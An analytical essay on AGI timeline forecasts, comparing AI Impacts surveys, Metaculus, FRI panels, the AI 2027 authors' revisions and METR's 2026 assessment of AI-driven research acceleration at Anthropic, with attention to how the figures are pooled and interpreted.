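Here F₁(t) is the first respondent's probability that the event has happened by date t, and N is the number of respondents. If one respondent gives HLMI an 80% chance by 2035 and another gives it 10%, the pooled forecast is 45%. Neither respondent believes that, so it would be wrong to report that "researchers think it's close to a coin toss".

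The average can still be a sensible forecast for someone who has no idea which of the two to trust, but it gives a confident minority a lot of influence. If a third person also says 10%, the mean is 33%, more than three times what the majority forecast. The median is 10%, but taking the median at every date discards the dissenter's view.

The combined forecast depends much less on how the curves are fitted than on how they are pooled. A gamma curve usually can't pass through all three of a respondent's points. For one person who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced these curves with ones that match every answer exactly, and the combined forecast hardly changed. Using the median, and treating HLMI and FAOL as one event with equal weight on each, changed it a lot.

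| Pooled forecast | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of the curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean of the curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both events together, median of the curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His figure of 2110 for FAOL differs slightly from the original 2116.) The 2843 figure comes from averaging and doesn't represent any respondent's opinion. Many respondents give FAOL a probability near zero for 2100, and many others give it a probability near one. As long as a fifth of them stay near zero, the average can't go much above 80%, however certain everyone else is.

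Combining the dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) gives equal weight to two answers that can't both be right, so the combined date of 2073 isn't obviously better than the HLMI date of 2047. Adamczewski combines them mainly because people will quote only one number, and without a combined figure they can choose the one they like. Of 20 articles he looked at that cited the survey, seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL, and six of those gave HLMI alone.

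He also recommends showing how much the respondents disagree. For automation by 2048, the middle half of their probabilities runs from 1% to 60%. The narrow band around the average curve in the original graphs shows only how precisely the survey measured the average, though a casual reader might take it for the range of opinion. The band gets narrower when more people answer, even if they disagree as much as before.

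### The survey of December 2024

AI Impacts collected answers for its next survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts invited 19,874 authors from the same six venues and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. After removing people invited by mistake, AI Impacts analysed 1,580 replies. The respondent numbers for all four surveys below come from its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

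| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | Wait from the survey | 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 years | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 37 years | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 years | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 years | 2098 |

The gap between the two events has narrowed to 56 years, still far too wide for two versions of the same question. The HLMI date moved five years earlier in fourteen months. This was slower than the shift after ChatGPT, but large for a period without a comparable public shock.

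AI Impacts surveyed researchers in December 2024 and published the results more than 18 months later. Respondents hadn't yet seen models win gold at the mathematics olympiad or coding agents work for hours at a time. If they have since revised their views as earlier respondents did, a survey today would give a date before 2042. That is a reasonable guess, but each survey samples different people, so nobody knows how much any individual researcher has changed their forecast.

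The sample may also skew the forecasts towards later dates. According to Portfolio, researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because their employers publish less and less at these venues. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that, among 25 leading researchers interviewed in August and September 2025, academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the companies. But Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. These biases would skew the results in opposite directions, and no one has measured either well enough to correct for it.

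A small poll from October 2026 gives much earlier dates. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the website Cybernews polled 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers. The poll defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. About 22% said AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years, and 19% expected it in three to five years.

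In total, 66% of respondents expected AGI within five years or thought it had arrived, which is different from a 66% probability of AGI. More than half said that AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, so some of them must have expected that breakthrough soon. The poll is weak evidence that researchers in general have changed their forecasts this much, because it had only 103 respondents and Cybernews didn't describe how it found them. Cybernews also asked about an easier event than HLMI, which requires machines to do every task, including physical ones, better than people and at lower cost.

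### Metaculus

AI Impacts asks each respondent once, but forecasters on Metaculus can change their answers whenever there is news. The site scores forecasters when a question resolves, so each question needs checkable criteria. The criteria for its two main AGI questions are very different.

The first asks when a "weakly general" AI will be publicly known. One system must pass a Turing test like the one for the Loebner Prize's silver medal, a contest for chatbots. It must also:

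- score at least 90% on a test of working out what pronouns refer to;
- do as well as a student at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam;
- explore all 24 rooms of the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

The second question requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and sound, in which the judges try to expose it. The same system must also control a robot that assembles a complicated model car, average 90% on a broad test of academic knowledge with at least 75% in every subject, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt.

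| When | Median for weakly general AI | Median for general AI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| March 2023 | About 2025 | About 2033 |
| April 2023 | – | 2031 |
| 2025 | – | 2031 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

The figure for 2025 comes from Grace and colleagues, and the last row comes from Metaculus's list of questions on 26 July 2026. By then, about 1,800 people had forecast the first event and about 1,900 the second.

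The forecast date for weakly general AI is back where it was before ChatGPT, even though language models have improved enormously. They have long been able to pass the question's exams easily, but nobody has held a Loebner contest since 2019, and AI companies have little commercial reason to train a chatbot on an old Atari game under the question's conditions. Forecasters are probably allowing some time for someone to run the tests, so the question has become a poor measure of AI's capabilities.

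The site's median date for general AI has barely changed since April 2023. A forecaster who thought AGI equally likely every year, and who learned nothing new, would have moved her median from 2031 to 2034 because time had passed. The site's median moved by about half that, so the small change doesn't mean that forecasters ignored three years of progress. The robot requirement also limits how far better chatbots can bring the date forward. A forecaster might expect AI to do every office job by 2029 and still choose 2033 because a robot must also assemble the model car.

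News reports of "Metaculus's forecast for AGI" can refer to either question, and in July 2026 their forecast dates were four years apart. Forecasters on the site also choose to take part, so Docker's objection to Leahy, that believers in early AGI may be overrepresented, still applies.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tries to reduce self-selection by recruiting its forecasters. It works with the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research identified the superforecasters. FRI held a tournament on threats to humanity in 2022 and published the results in 2023. According to Grace and colleagues, the forecasters on AI risk included 88 superforecasters, 59 experts on AI, nuclear weapons or biological risks, and 15 experts on existential risk in general. The forecasters made their forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and could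 revise them.

The superforecasters gave AGI about a 1% chance of arriving by 2030, 21% by 2050 and 75% by 2100. Because the long-range forecasts will take decades to check, FRI also asked about the next few years. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) compared those near-term forecasts with what had happened.

| What AI achieved by mid-2025 | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
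|---|---|---|
| The observed score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The observed score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| The observed score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, and the superforecasters were further off. Their median date for the olympiad gold was 2035 and the experts' was 2030, but AI won it in July 2025. Across all the subjects in the tournament, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. Superforecasters usually start from how often things have happened in the past, which tends to work well but can miss a sudden acceleration.

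The four failures are related, because anyone who underestimated how much language models would gain from more computing power and better training would have been wrong about all of them. The results are strong evidence against the superforecasters' assumptions about progress on tests, but weaker evidence against their estimate of a 21% chance of AGI by 2050, because passing tests has turned out to be easier than doing a job.

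### The institute's expert panel

FRI now repeatedly surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Participants make specific, measurable forecasts, which FRI scores over time, according to a *Bloomberg* article carried by Insider.gr. For example, Portfolio reports that the experts expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median forecast was 10%. The public expected less progress than the experts on 71% of the forecasts, and the median expert expected far less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies.

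The experts differ widely. When FRI asked them in 2025 whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, a quarter gave a probability of 81% or more and another quarter gave 30% or less, according to Sarma and colleagues. As a group, they were still more optimistic than the 2023 survey's respondents, who expected the chance to reach 50% only around 2050.

In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), FRI reports a median date for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. AGI here means AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and it counts as having arrived when most panellists agree that it has. The dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median panellist thought 80% likely.

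Without that assumption, the chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly

0.8 × 50% = 40%

The panel's unconditional median must therefore be later than 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% only when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5%, and the reported medians don't show when that happens. A headline that experts expect AGI by 2050 would overstate their confidence.

FRI's experts gave a later date than AI Impacts respondents gave for HLMI, even though HLMI also requires machines to do physical work. FRI required performance above the 90th percentile, which may explain some of the difference, but HLMI sets a high standard too. FRI's date is still much earlier than the AI Impacts date of 2098 for FAOL, so the wording of a survey question can matter more than who answers it.

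The panel may be underestimating AI progress, as the tournament did. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), FRI writes that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Todd compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results. He found that superforecasters and the public had expected much slower progress than occurred, experts somewhat slower, and company leaders slightly faster. His rule of thumb is that what the leaders promised in six months usually took six to 18 months.

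Todd includes his own forecasts among those that were too slow. But 18 months is a short period, and it happened to favour people who expected rapid progress. The company leaders' accuracy over such a short period only weakly supports their dates for AGI.

The size of the superforecasters' past errors is not a reliable basis for correcting the panel's dates. In 2022 they expected the olympiad gold to take 13 years, and it took three. Shrinking their new 21-year wait for AGI in the same proportion gives about five years, or 2031. However, by 2026 they knew about the olympiad and had presumably allowed for it already, so the full correction would count the same evidence twice. There is also no reason to expect forecasts about a mathematics contest and forecasts about every office job in the economy to be wrong by the same proportion.

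### Herbert Simon and the older record

Earlier AI researchers made the opposite mistake and expected human-level AI too soon. In 1965 Herbert Simon, who had helped write some of the first AI programs and later won the Nobel Prize in economics, predicted that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". He was forecasting only what machines could do, and thought people would keep jobs in which they had a comparative advantage. Even so, the prediction was wrong, because in 1985 computers still couldn't reliably recognise a cat or follow a conversation.

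Simon had seen programs prove theorems in logic, which is hard for people, and he assumed that tasks people find easier would follow, but those turned out to be much harder for machines. In the late 1950s he and Allen Newell had also predicted that a computer would be chess champion within ten years. It took about forty years for IBM's Deep Blue to beat Garry Kasparov.

*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) attributes academics' dislike of speculation to the "AI winters", when the field had a reputation for overpromising. If that dislike also affects survey answers, respondents may give late dates partly to avoid being embarrassed as Simon was.

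In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied the record more systematically, using a collection of 257 AI predictions made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. They reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the middle of a range or the year given 50% probability. They labelled each predictor as an expert or a non-expert, then compared how far ahead the two groups' dates were.

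Over a third of the predictions Armstrong and Sotala studied put human-level AI about 15 to 25 years away. The pattern was much the same for experts, non-experts and predictions that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular joke that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying, and found no good evidence for it. They concluded that expertise in AI did little to improve predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, perhaps because researchers had never had feedback to learn from.

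Their data have serious limits. The compilers included whatever predictions they could find, and someone who expects human-level AI in 300 years is less likely to publish a date than someone who expects it in 20. The comparison with failed predictions is also weaker than it looks, because the failures were bound to be short-range. A prediction made in 1990 could have failed by 2012 only if it named a date less than 22 years away. Turning a range into a single year discards any uncertainty the predictor expressed.

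Surveys avoid some of these problems by asking everyone the same question at the same time. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 that asked several groups of experts when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were a 50% chance by 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Eleven or twelve years later, AI Impacts got 2042 for a harder event. If experts always said human-level AI was twenty years away, Müller and Bostrom would have found a date around 2033.

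But the median wait forecast in the AI Impacts surveys has shrunk from 45 years to 18, and the answers from 2023 and 2024 both fall inside Armstrong and Sotala's range. Researchers may have reached these forecasts by following the evidence, or they may have settled on the same wait as their predecessors because it felt comfortable. A survey in 2030 would help distinguish these explanations, since a median of about 2048 would mean researchers still expected an 18-year wait, while a median near 2035 would mean their forecast wait had continued to shrink.

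## The AI 2027 authors' forecasts, 2025 to 2026

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, has published its members' forecasts repeatedly since April 2025 and has usually explained the changes. This lets readers follow individual researchers' forecasts over time, which the AI Impacts surveys don't allow. The group moved its forecasts to later dates during 2025 and to earlier dates during 2026. By November 2026 the authors again expected AI to take over AI research in 2027, the year in which they set their original scenario.

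### The milestones and the medians

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month story in which AI automates AI research and an intelligence explosion follows. Scott Alexander, a co-author, wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* on his blog Astral Codex Ten that Kokotajlo's median forecast for the explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was writing. They kept the story in 2027 because he still thought that year the most likely, and because it "would be annoying to change". Alexander suggested reading the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed, which means the group saw about a one-in-five chance that events would move at least that fast.

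The later forecasts mostly concern three milestones:

- An automated coder is AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
- A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.
- Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, so it could automate all white-collar work.

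| Published | Milestone | Forecaster | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | Kokotajlo | 2028 |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | Other authors | Late 2020s to early 2030s |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo | Late 2029 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Lifland | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo | Mid-2028 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Lifland | Mid-2030 |
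| August 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo | November 2027 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | Halstead | January 2029 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | Lifland | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | SAR | Kokotajlo | About the end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | SAR | All authors | 2027 |
| November 2026 | TED-AI | All authors | No median given; 35–65% chance before 2028 |

Kokotajlo's 2028 median was for an intelligence explosion, while his late 2029 median was for an automated coder. The coder should arrive first, so his median for the explosion must have moved later by at least a year during 2025, and probably by more.

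The December 2025 dates came from a new computer simulation, the AI Futures Model. The group said its date for full automation of coding was about three years later than the old model's, mostly because in the new model, AI speeds up AI research less before that point. That year, Ryan Greenblatt also came to think early dates were less likely. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he wrote that he had thought unusually fast progress in 2025 was quite plausible, but it hadn't happened. Most scenarios in which AI fully automated AI research before 2028 now seemed to him to require a trend-breaking advance.

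In January 2026, the AI 2027 authors corrected newspaper reports about their forecasts. Those reports measured the delay in the group's forecast from 2027, which was the mode. The delay is a year shorter when measured from Kokotajlo's median.

### How a task length becomes a date

The group's model originally relied on METR's time horizons. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, has AI models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to each model's results:

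P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a task takes a person, h is the time horizon at 50% success, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Greenblatt expected time horizons of 16 hours at 50% success and three hours at 80% at the end of 2026, which corresponds to a β of about 0.8.

Measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human puts very different tests on one scale. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR's original study combined three sets of tasks. One had 66 small steps from software work that take one to 30 seconds, and another had research problems on which most experts make progress in eight hours. No single test could have been easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for the models of 2025. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the 50% horizon as about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5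 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

METR first estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. In January 2026 it added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, and its estimate of the growth rate rose. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, puts the new rate at tenfold a year and forecasts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizable share of spending on computing.

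Second Thoughts argued that METR's original time-horizon study was little evidence about AGI, except against the most aggressive forecasts, though many readers took it as confirmation that AGI would arrive within five years. To turn a time horizon into a date for AGI, a forecaster has to decide how long a horizon an automated coder would need. The AI Futures Project then estimates how much effective computing power (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) a model with that horizon would take, and its simulation projects when a company will have that much. The simulation also accounts for AI speeding up the research, so effective computing power grows faster as more of the work is automated.

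In April 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier, partly because Kokotajlo changed two of these inputs. He shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four and, impressed by Opus 4.6, lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. If a model in early 2026 could do one-hour tasks 80% of the time, a horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours, would be 11 doublings away. At four months each, those doublings would take 44 months, until late 2029. With his old inputs, it would take 69 months, until late 2031. Most of the difference comes from the faster doubling, since cutting the requirement from three years to one saves only about six months.

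Both dates are later than the medians Kokotajlo gave, because his model allows horizons to grow faster than a steady exponential. How much faster is largely a matter of judgment. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* lists this reliance on judgment as a "huge" weakness of the method and adds that perhaps no finite horizon on METR's tests corresponds to an automated coder.

The group also updated in April because coding agents had become far more popular. Anthropic's Claude Code had reached an annualized revenue of over $2.5 billion nine months after its release. Some researchers at AI companies also kept saying that automation was close. The group gave this a little weight, because if nobody at the companies had expected an automated coder by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt there would be one by then. Its medians for TED-AI moved about 1.5 years earlier, along with those for the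 automated coder.

### Measuring the speed of programmers instead

In August the group added two more ways to estimate the arrival of an automated coder. One uses AI companies' revenue. The other, which the authors preferred, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the simplest version assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. The wait is then

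T = D × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

where u is the uplift today, U is the uplift of an automated coder and D is the doubling time. Kokotajlo's medians were 2, 20 and five months. These give 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and an automated coder in May 2028. He gave an earlier overall median, November 2027, because he also weighed the full model and the other methods.

The date depends heavily on today's uplift, which nobody has measured well. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift in an April survey, and an uplift that large would bring the date forward to autumn 2027. A METR experiment had found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, although METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. An uplift of 1.04 would push the date back to 2030. Staff surveys may exaggerate uplift, but if the exaggeration is constant, they can still show how fast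 uplift is growing.

Kokotajlo got similar dates from all three methods. He and his co-authors found this somewhat encouraging but remained very unsure. Lifland's 80% interval for an automated coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

The group also checked its scenario against events, judging in April that the world was moving about 65% as fast as in *AI 2027*, and in August 70 to 90%. A critic at Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction, while the group's own estimate put uplift at only 17% of what the scenario predicted. One of the scenario's authors replied that AI companies' revenue had since exceeded the scenario's prediction. Revenue is better evidence of usefulness than a benchmark score, but customers might pay for a coding assistant that makes programmers only a little faster.

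### METR inside Anthropic

METR staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They saw scores for unreleased models, data on training methods and computing power, staff surveys and internal documents, and they interviewed about 15 people. METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

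Their main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index. Anthropic's models had gained points 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also considered its other evidence and judged that progress was about twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025. It said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3.

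Much of the acceleration shows up only in models that the public can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three such models, which Anthropic finished training between July and October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that Anthropic had already published a figure of 1.7 in its safety document for Claude Haiku 5.5, and that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models.

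METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power had not caused the change. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it had lasted. METR guessed that AI's help with research accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and warned that this number was very uncertain. The 80% applies to the extra speed and not to the whole 1.9, so the pace due to AI is

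1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

or about 1.7 times the old rate. With METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3, the same calculation gives anything from 1.2 to 2.6, before allowing for any error in the 80%. This 1.7 is a different quantity from the one in the Haiku document, which measured acceleration from all causes.

AI helped mostly by assisting people. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was making few fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that these would soon matter more. In informal polls on the company's chat system, employees who used the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into them and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company equally faster.

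METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop the acceleration in the following 12 months, such as a shortage of data or of computing power for experiments, and found no strong evidence of any. It wasn't confident in this finding, because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as new information came in.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The reasoning behind the 80% and the analysis of bottlenecks are largely missing. METR was allowed to disclose the removals, and it acknowledged that readers must rely on its judgment far more than they should have to on such an important question. Members of its team still disagreed after seeing all the evidence.

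Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his.

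Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it invited METR in, and investors might welcome news that its models were improving twice as fast. But Anthropic's safety policy commits it to stronger security and closer monitoring if progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, provided AI is a plausible cause. In August the company said it hadn't reached that threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. If Anthropic had wanted only good publicity, it would have had little reason to invite a review that could reach that second conclusion.

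### Why the group moved to 2027

Five days after METR's report, the group published a new forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). They wrote that the report had influenced them more than any other single source. They calculated that a speedup to 1.7 times the old pace, due to AI alone, was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of so large an acceleration by November below 4%.

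A 1.7-fold increase in overall progress requires a much larger increase in researchers' speed. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, using a doubling of the rate of progress as her example. Progress comes from better software and from more computing power for training. If computing power keeps growing at the same rate, software has to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. The required speedup in software is 2 + c, where c is the contribution of computing power divided by that of software. Her estimate of 2.5 to 3 corresponds to a c between 0.5 and 1.

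Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, software progress grows with the square root of labour:

software progress ∝ √(labour × computing for experiments)

A factor of 2 to 3 in software therefore requires a factor of 4 to 9 in labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the required speed-up keeps rising. Cotra settled on a requirement that researchers do everything about ten times as fast. This would help much more than having ten times as many researchers. Her figure is close to the 12 that staff reported, but METR doubts those polls, so the agreement is only weak support for her estimate.

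Lifland and colleagues tried several ways of extending the new trend to a superhuman AI researcher.

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth of uplift for each point gained on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
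| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only runs of the full model that show a 1.7-fold acceleration by November 2026 | February 2027 |

The methods' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because most of them use Anthropic data from roughly the same year. If Anthropic's recent pace was unusual, those methods are all wrong in the same direction.

The February date deserves the least weight. The group got it by keeping only the rare simulated histories that matched METR's finding, and those had unusual settings. In the typical one, AI had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026, but OpenAI's staff still said in November that its agents lacked research judgment. When the group also required an acceleration of 1.2 in May, which implied slower growth since then, the dates moved later. The authors couldn't establish why their model had gone wrong,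 and warned that they had published quickly and might have made errors.

Their forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, although the companies had been discussing one for two months and the authors were calling for one. Their overall probability of SAR in 2027 must therefore be lower than their probability assuming no such slowdown.

### Other forecasters' reactions

Cotra, whose median forecast in 2023 was 13 years until AI could do remote jobs, called METR's report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. She noted that simply extending a compounding acceleration would give superintelligence within a year. She now works at METR but had no part in the study and hasn't seen the unredacted version. In her reading, Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Anthropic had told prospective investors that week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

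thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, collects other responses. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, so METR's estimate surprised him too. Benjamin Todd extended Anthropic's data on automation and got AI leading the company's research by mid-2027, and perhaps nearly full automation by the end of that year. The forecaster Peter Wildeford pointed out that the acceleration is visible only when unreleased models are included. Outside these discussions, Paul Christiano was warning of 18 months.

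The newsletter's author changed his forecast only slightly and wondered why so many people were surprised. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.5 or more in its safety document for Claude Opus 5.5. His complaint is fair about the test scores, since anyone who thought them important could have shortened their timeline in September. But a company's figures about itself are weaker evidence than an outside check of them, and METR also judged how much of the change was due to AI.

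### Real work at OpenAI and Google

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technologist Ramez Naam argues that these forecasts rest on the wrong data. He compares METR's time horizons and the *AI 2027* scenario with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about real work inside the companies. The real tasks are messier, and AI can complete only much shorter ones. He adds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal time horizon at 80% success rose far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. He doesn't accuse the forecasters of dishonesty, and says they built their models when there was nothing better to use.

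The success rates that OpenAI published in November for two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour tasks make it possible to check this roughly. Treating the tasks as about 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, and fitting METR's type of curve through each month's pair of rates, gives these horizons:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 50 minutes | About 2 hours 15 minutes |
| 80% | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

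Naam is right about the level, since the 16 hours or more that METR measured for an early Mythos Preview is at least seven times what OpenAI's agents managed on real tasks in October. He also seems to be right about reliability, since the horizon at 80% success barely moved. Those figures are very uncertain, though, because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than those in the data. The horizon at 50% success doubled about every five months, slightly slower than the four months Kokotajlo assumed in April.

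Naam's data and METR's finding can both be correct. OpenAI counts tasks that agents finish alone, while Anthropic's acceleration came mostly from people working with AI. An agent that fails two times out of three still saves time if a researcher can quickly tell when it has failed. Suppose she spends 20 minutes assigning a six-hour task and checking the result, and the agent succeeds 35% of the time, as OpenAI's agents did on tasks of about that length in October. On average, she saves about 1.8 hours per task and finishes such tasks 1.4 times as fast.

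But 1.4 is far below Cotra's ten. If Anthropic's researchers are ten times as fast, their agents must be far better than OpenAI's or help in ways that such success rates don't measure, such as by running many experiments at once. Naam used little data from Anthropic because the company hasn't published figures as detailed as OpenAI's, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. His objection is strongest against the step from today's acceleration to SAR, because a company that dismissed its researchers would have nobody to catch the agents' failures.

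### Narrow tests and a slow start

METR warns that Anthropic's index covers tasks whose results are easy to verify, and that progress on these may overstate progress in general. AI companies can train models directly on such tasks, since a computer can score every attempt. A company might double its speed on them while improving no faster at choosing research questions. METR also saw some evidence that the index may understate progress, because it had sometimes risen more slowly than AI's effects on real work.

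The comparison period also matters, because if Anthropic's early progress was unusually slow, ordinary progress afterwards would look like an acceleration. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) gives the recent trend on the index as 29 points a year. Dividing by 1.9 gives about 15 a year before October 2025, close to Epoch's estimate of 14 for the leading models of all companies. The two indexes may not have exactly the same scale, but the similarity is a reason to doubt that Anthropic started from a particularly low rate. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, driven by reasoning models. Those models appeared during METR's comparison period, so that period already includes part of the earlier speed-up.

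A moderate change in the assumed normal rate changes the estimate a lot. If Anthropic's normal rate was 20 points a year, its progress accelerated by a factor of 1.45, and attributing 80% of the extra speed to AI gives a factor of only 1.36. OpenAI's models have recently gained points only 17% faster than Epoch's trend, so an acceleration of 1.9 doesn't seem to be happening everywhere.

dprkay redrew the chart in several ways and found that another pattern fits it quite well. Scores jump once with Anthropic's larger Mythos models and then rise 1.63 times as fast as before. METR had argued against a jump with no later acceleration, but this version has both. It would reduce AI's contribution to about 1.5 if the 80% still applied. The jump would also be a single gain from a larger model, which a forecaster shouldn't expect to happen again every year.

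METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), looked at public models two weeks later. It describes abilities useful for AI research as improving rapidly while becoming harder to measure. This fits the trouble METR already had with tasks longer than 16 hours, and it means the evidence is getting less precise as the group's predicted date approaches.

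### Moving later, then earlier

A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* asked the authors how volatile their estimates were, and whether big swings could happen "in a moment with little warning". One such swing happened in November. A forecaster can change direction without having made a mistake, because conservation of expected evidence, the rule Leahy relied on, requires only that the possible revisions average out to zero.

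The size of the swings is a better test. For a consistent forecaster whose probability for an event is p, the squares of her revisions should on average add up to the fall in her uncertainty:

expected sum of (change in p)² = starting p(1 − p) − expected later p(1 − p)

The AI 2027 authors haven't published their probability of SAR by the end of 2027 at every date. Suppose Kokotajlo's was 40% in April 2025, 15% that December, 30% in August 2026 and 60% in November. If a forecaster updates correctly, the squared changes in his probability p should add up, on average, to the fall in p(1 − p). Here they add up to 0.175, but p(1 − p) is 0.24 at both ends, so he would have moved a great deal without becoming more certain. Because the rule holds only on average, one forecaster's history can't prove that he overreacts, but this one would suggest giving each new date less weight than he does.

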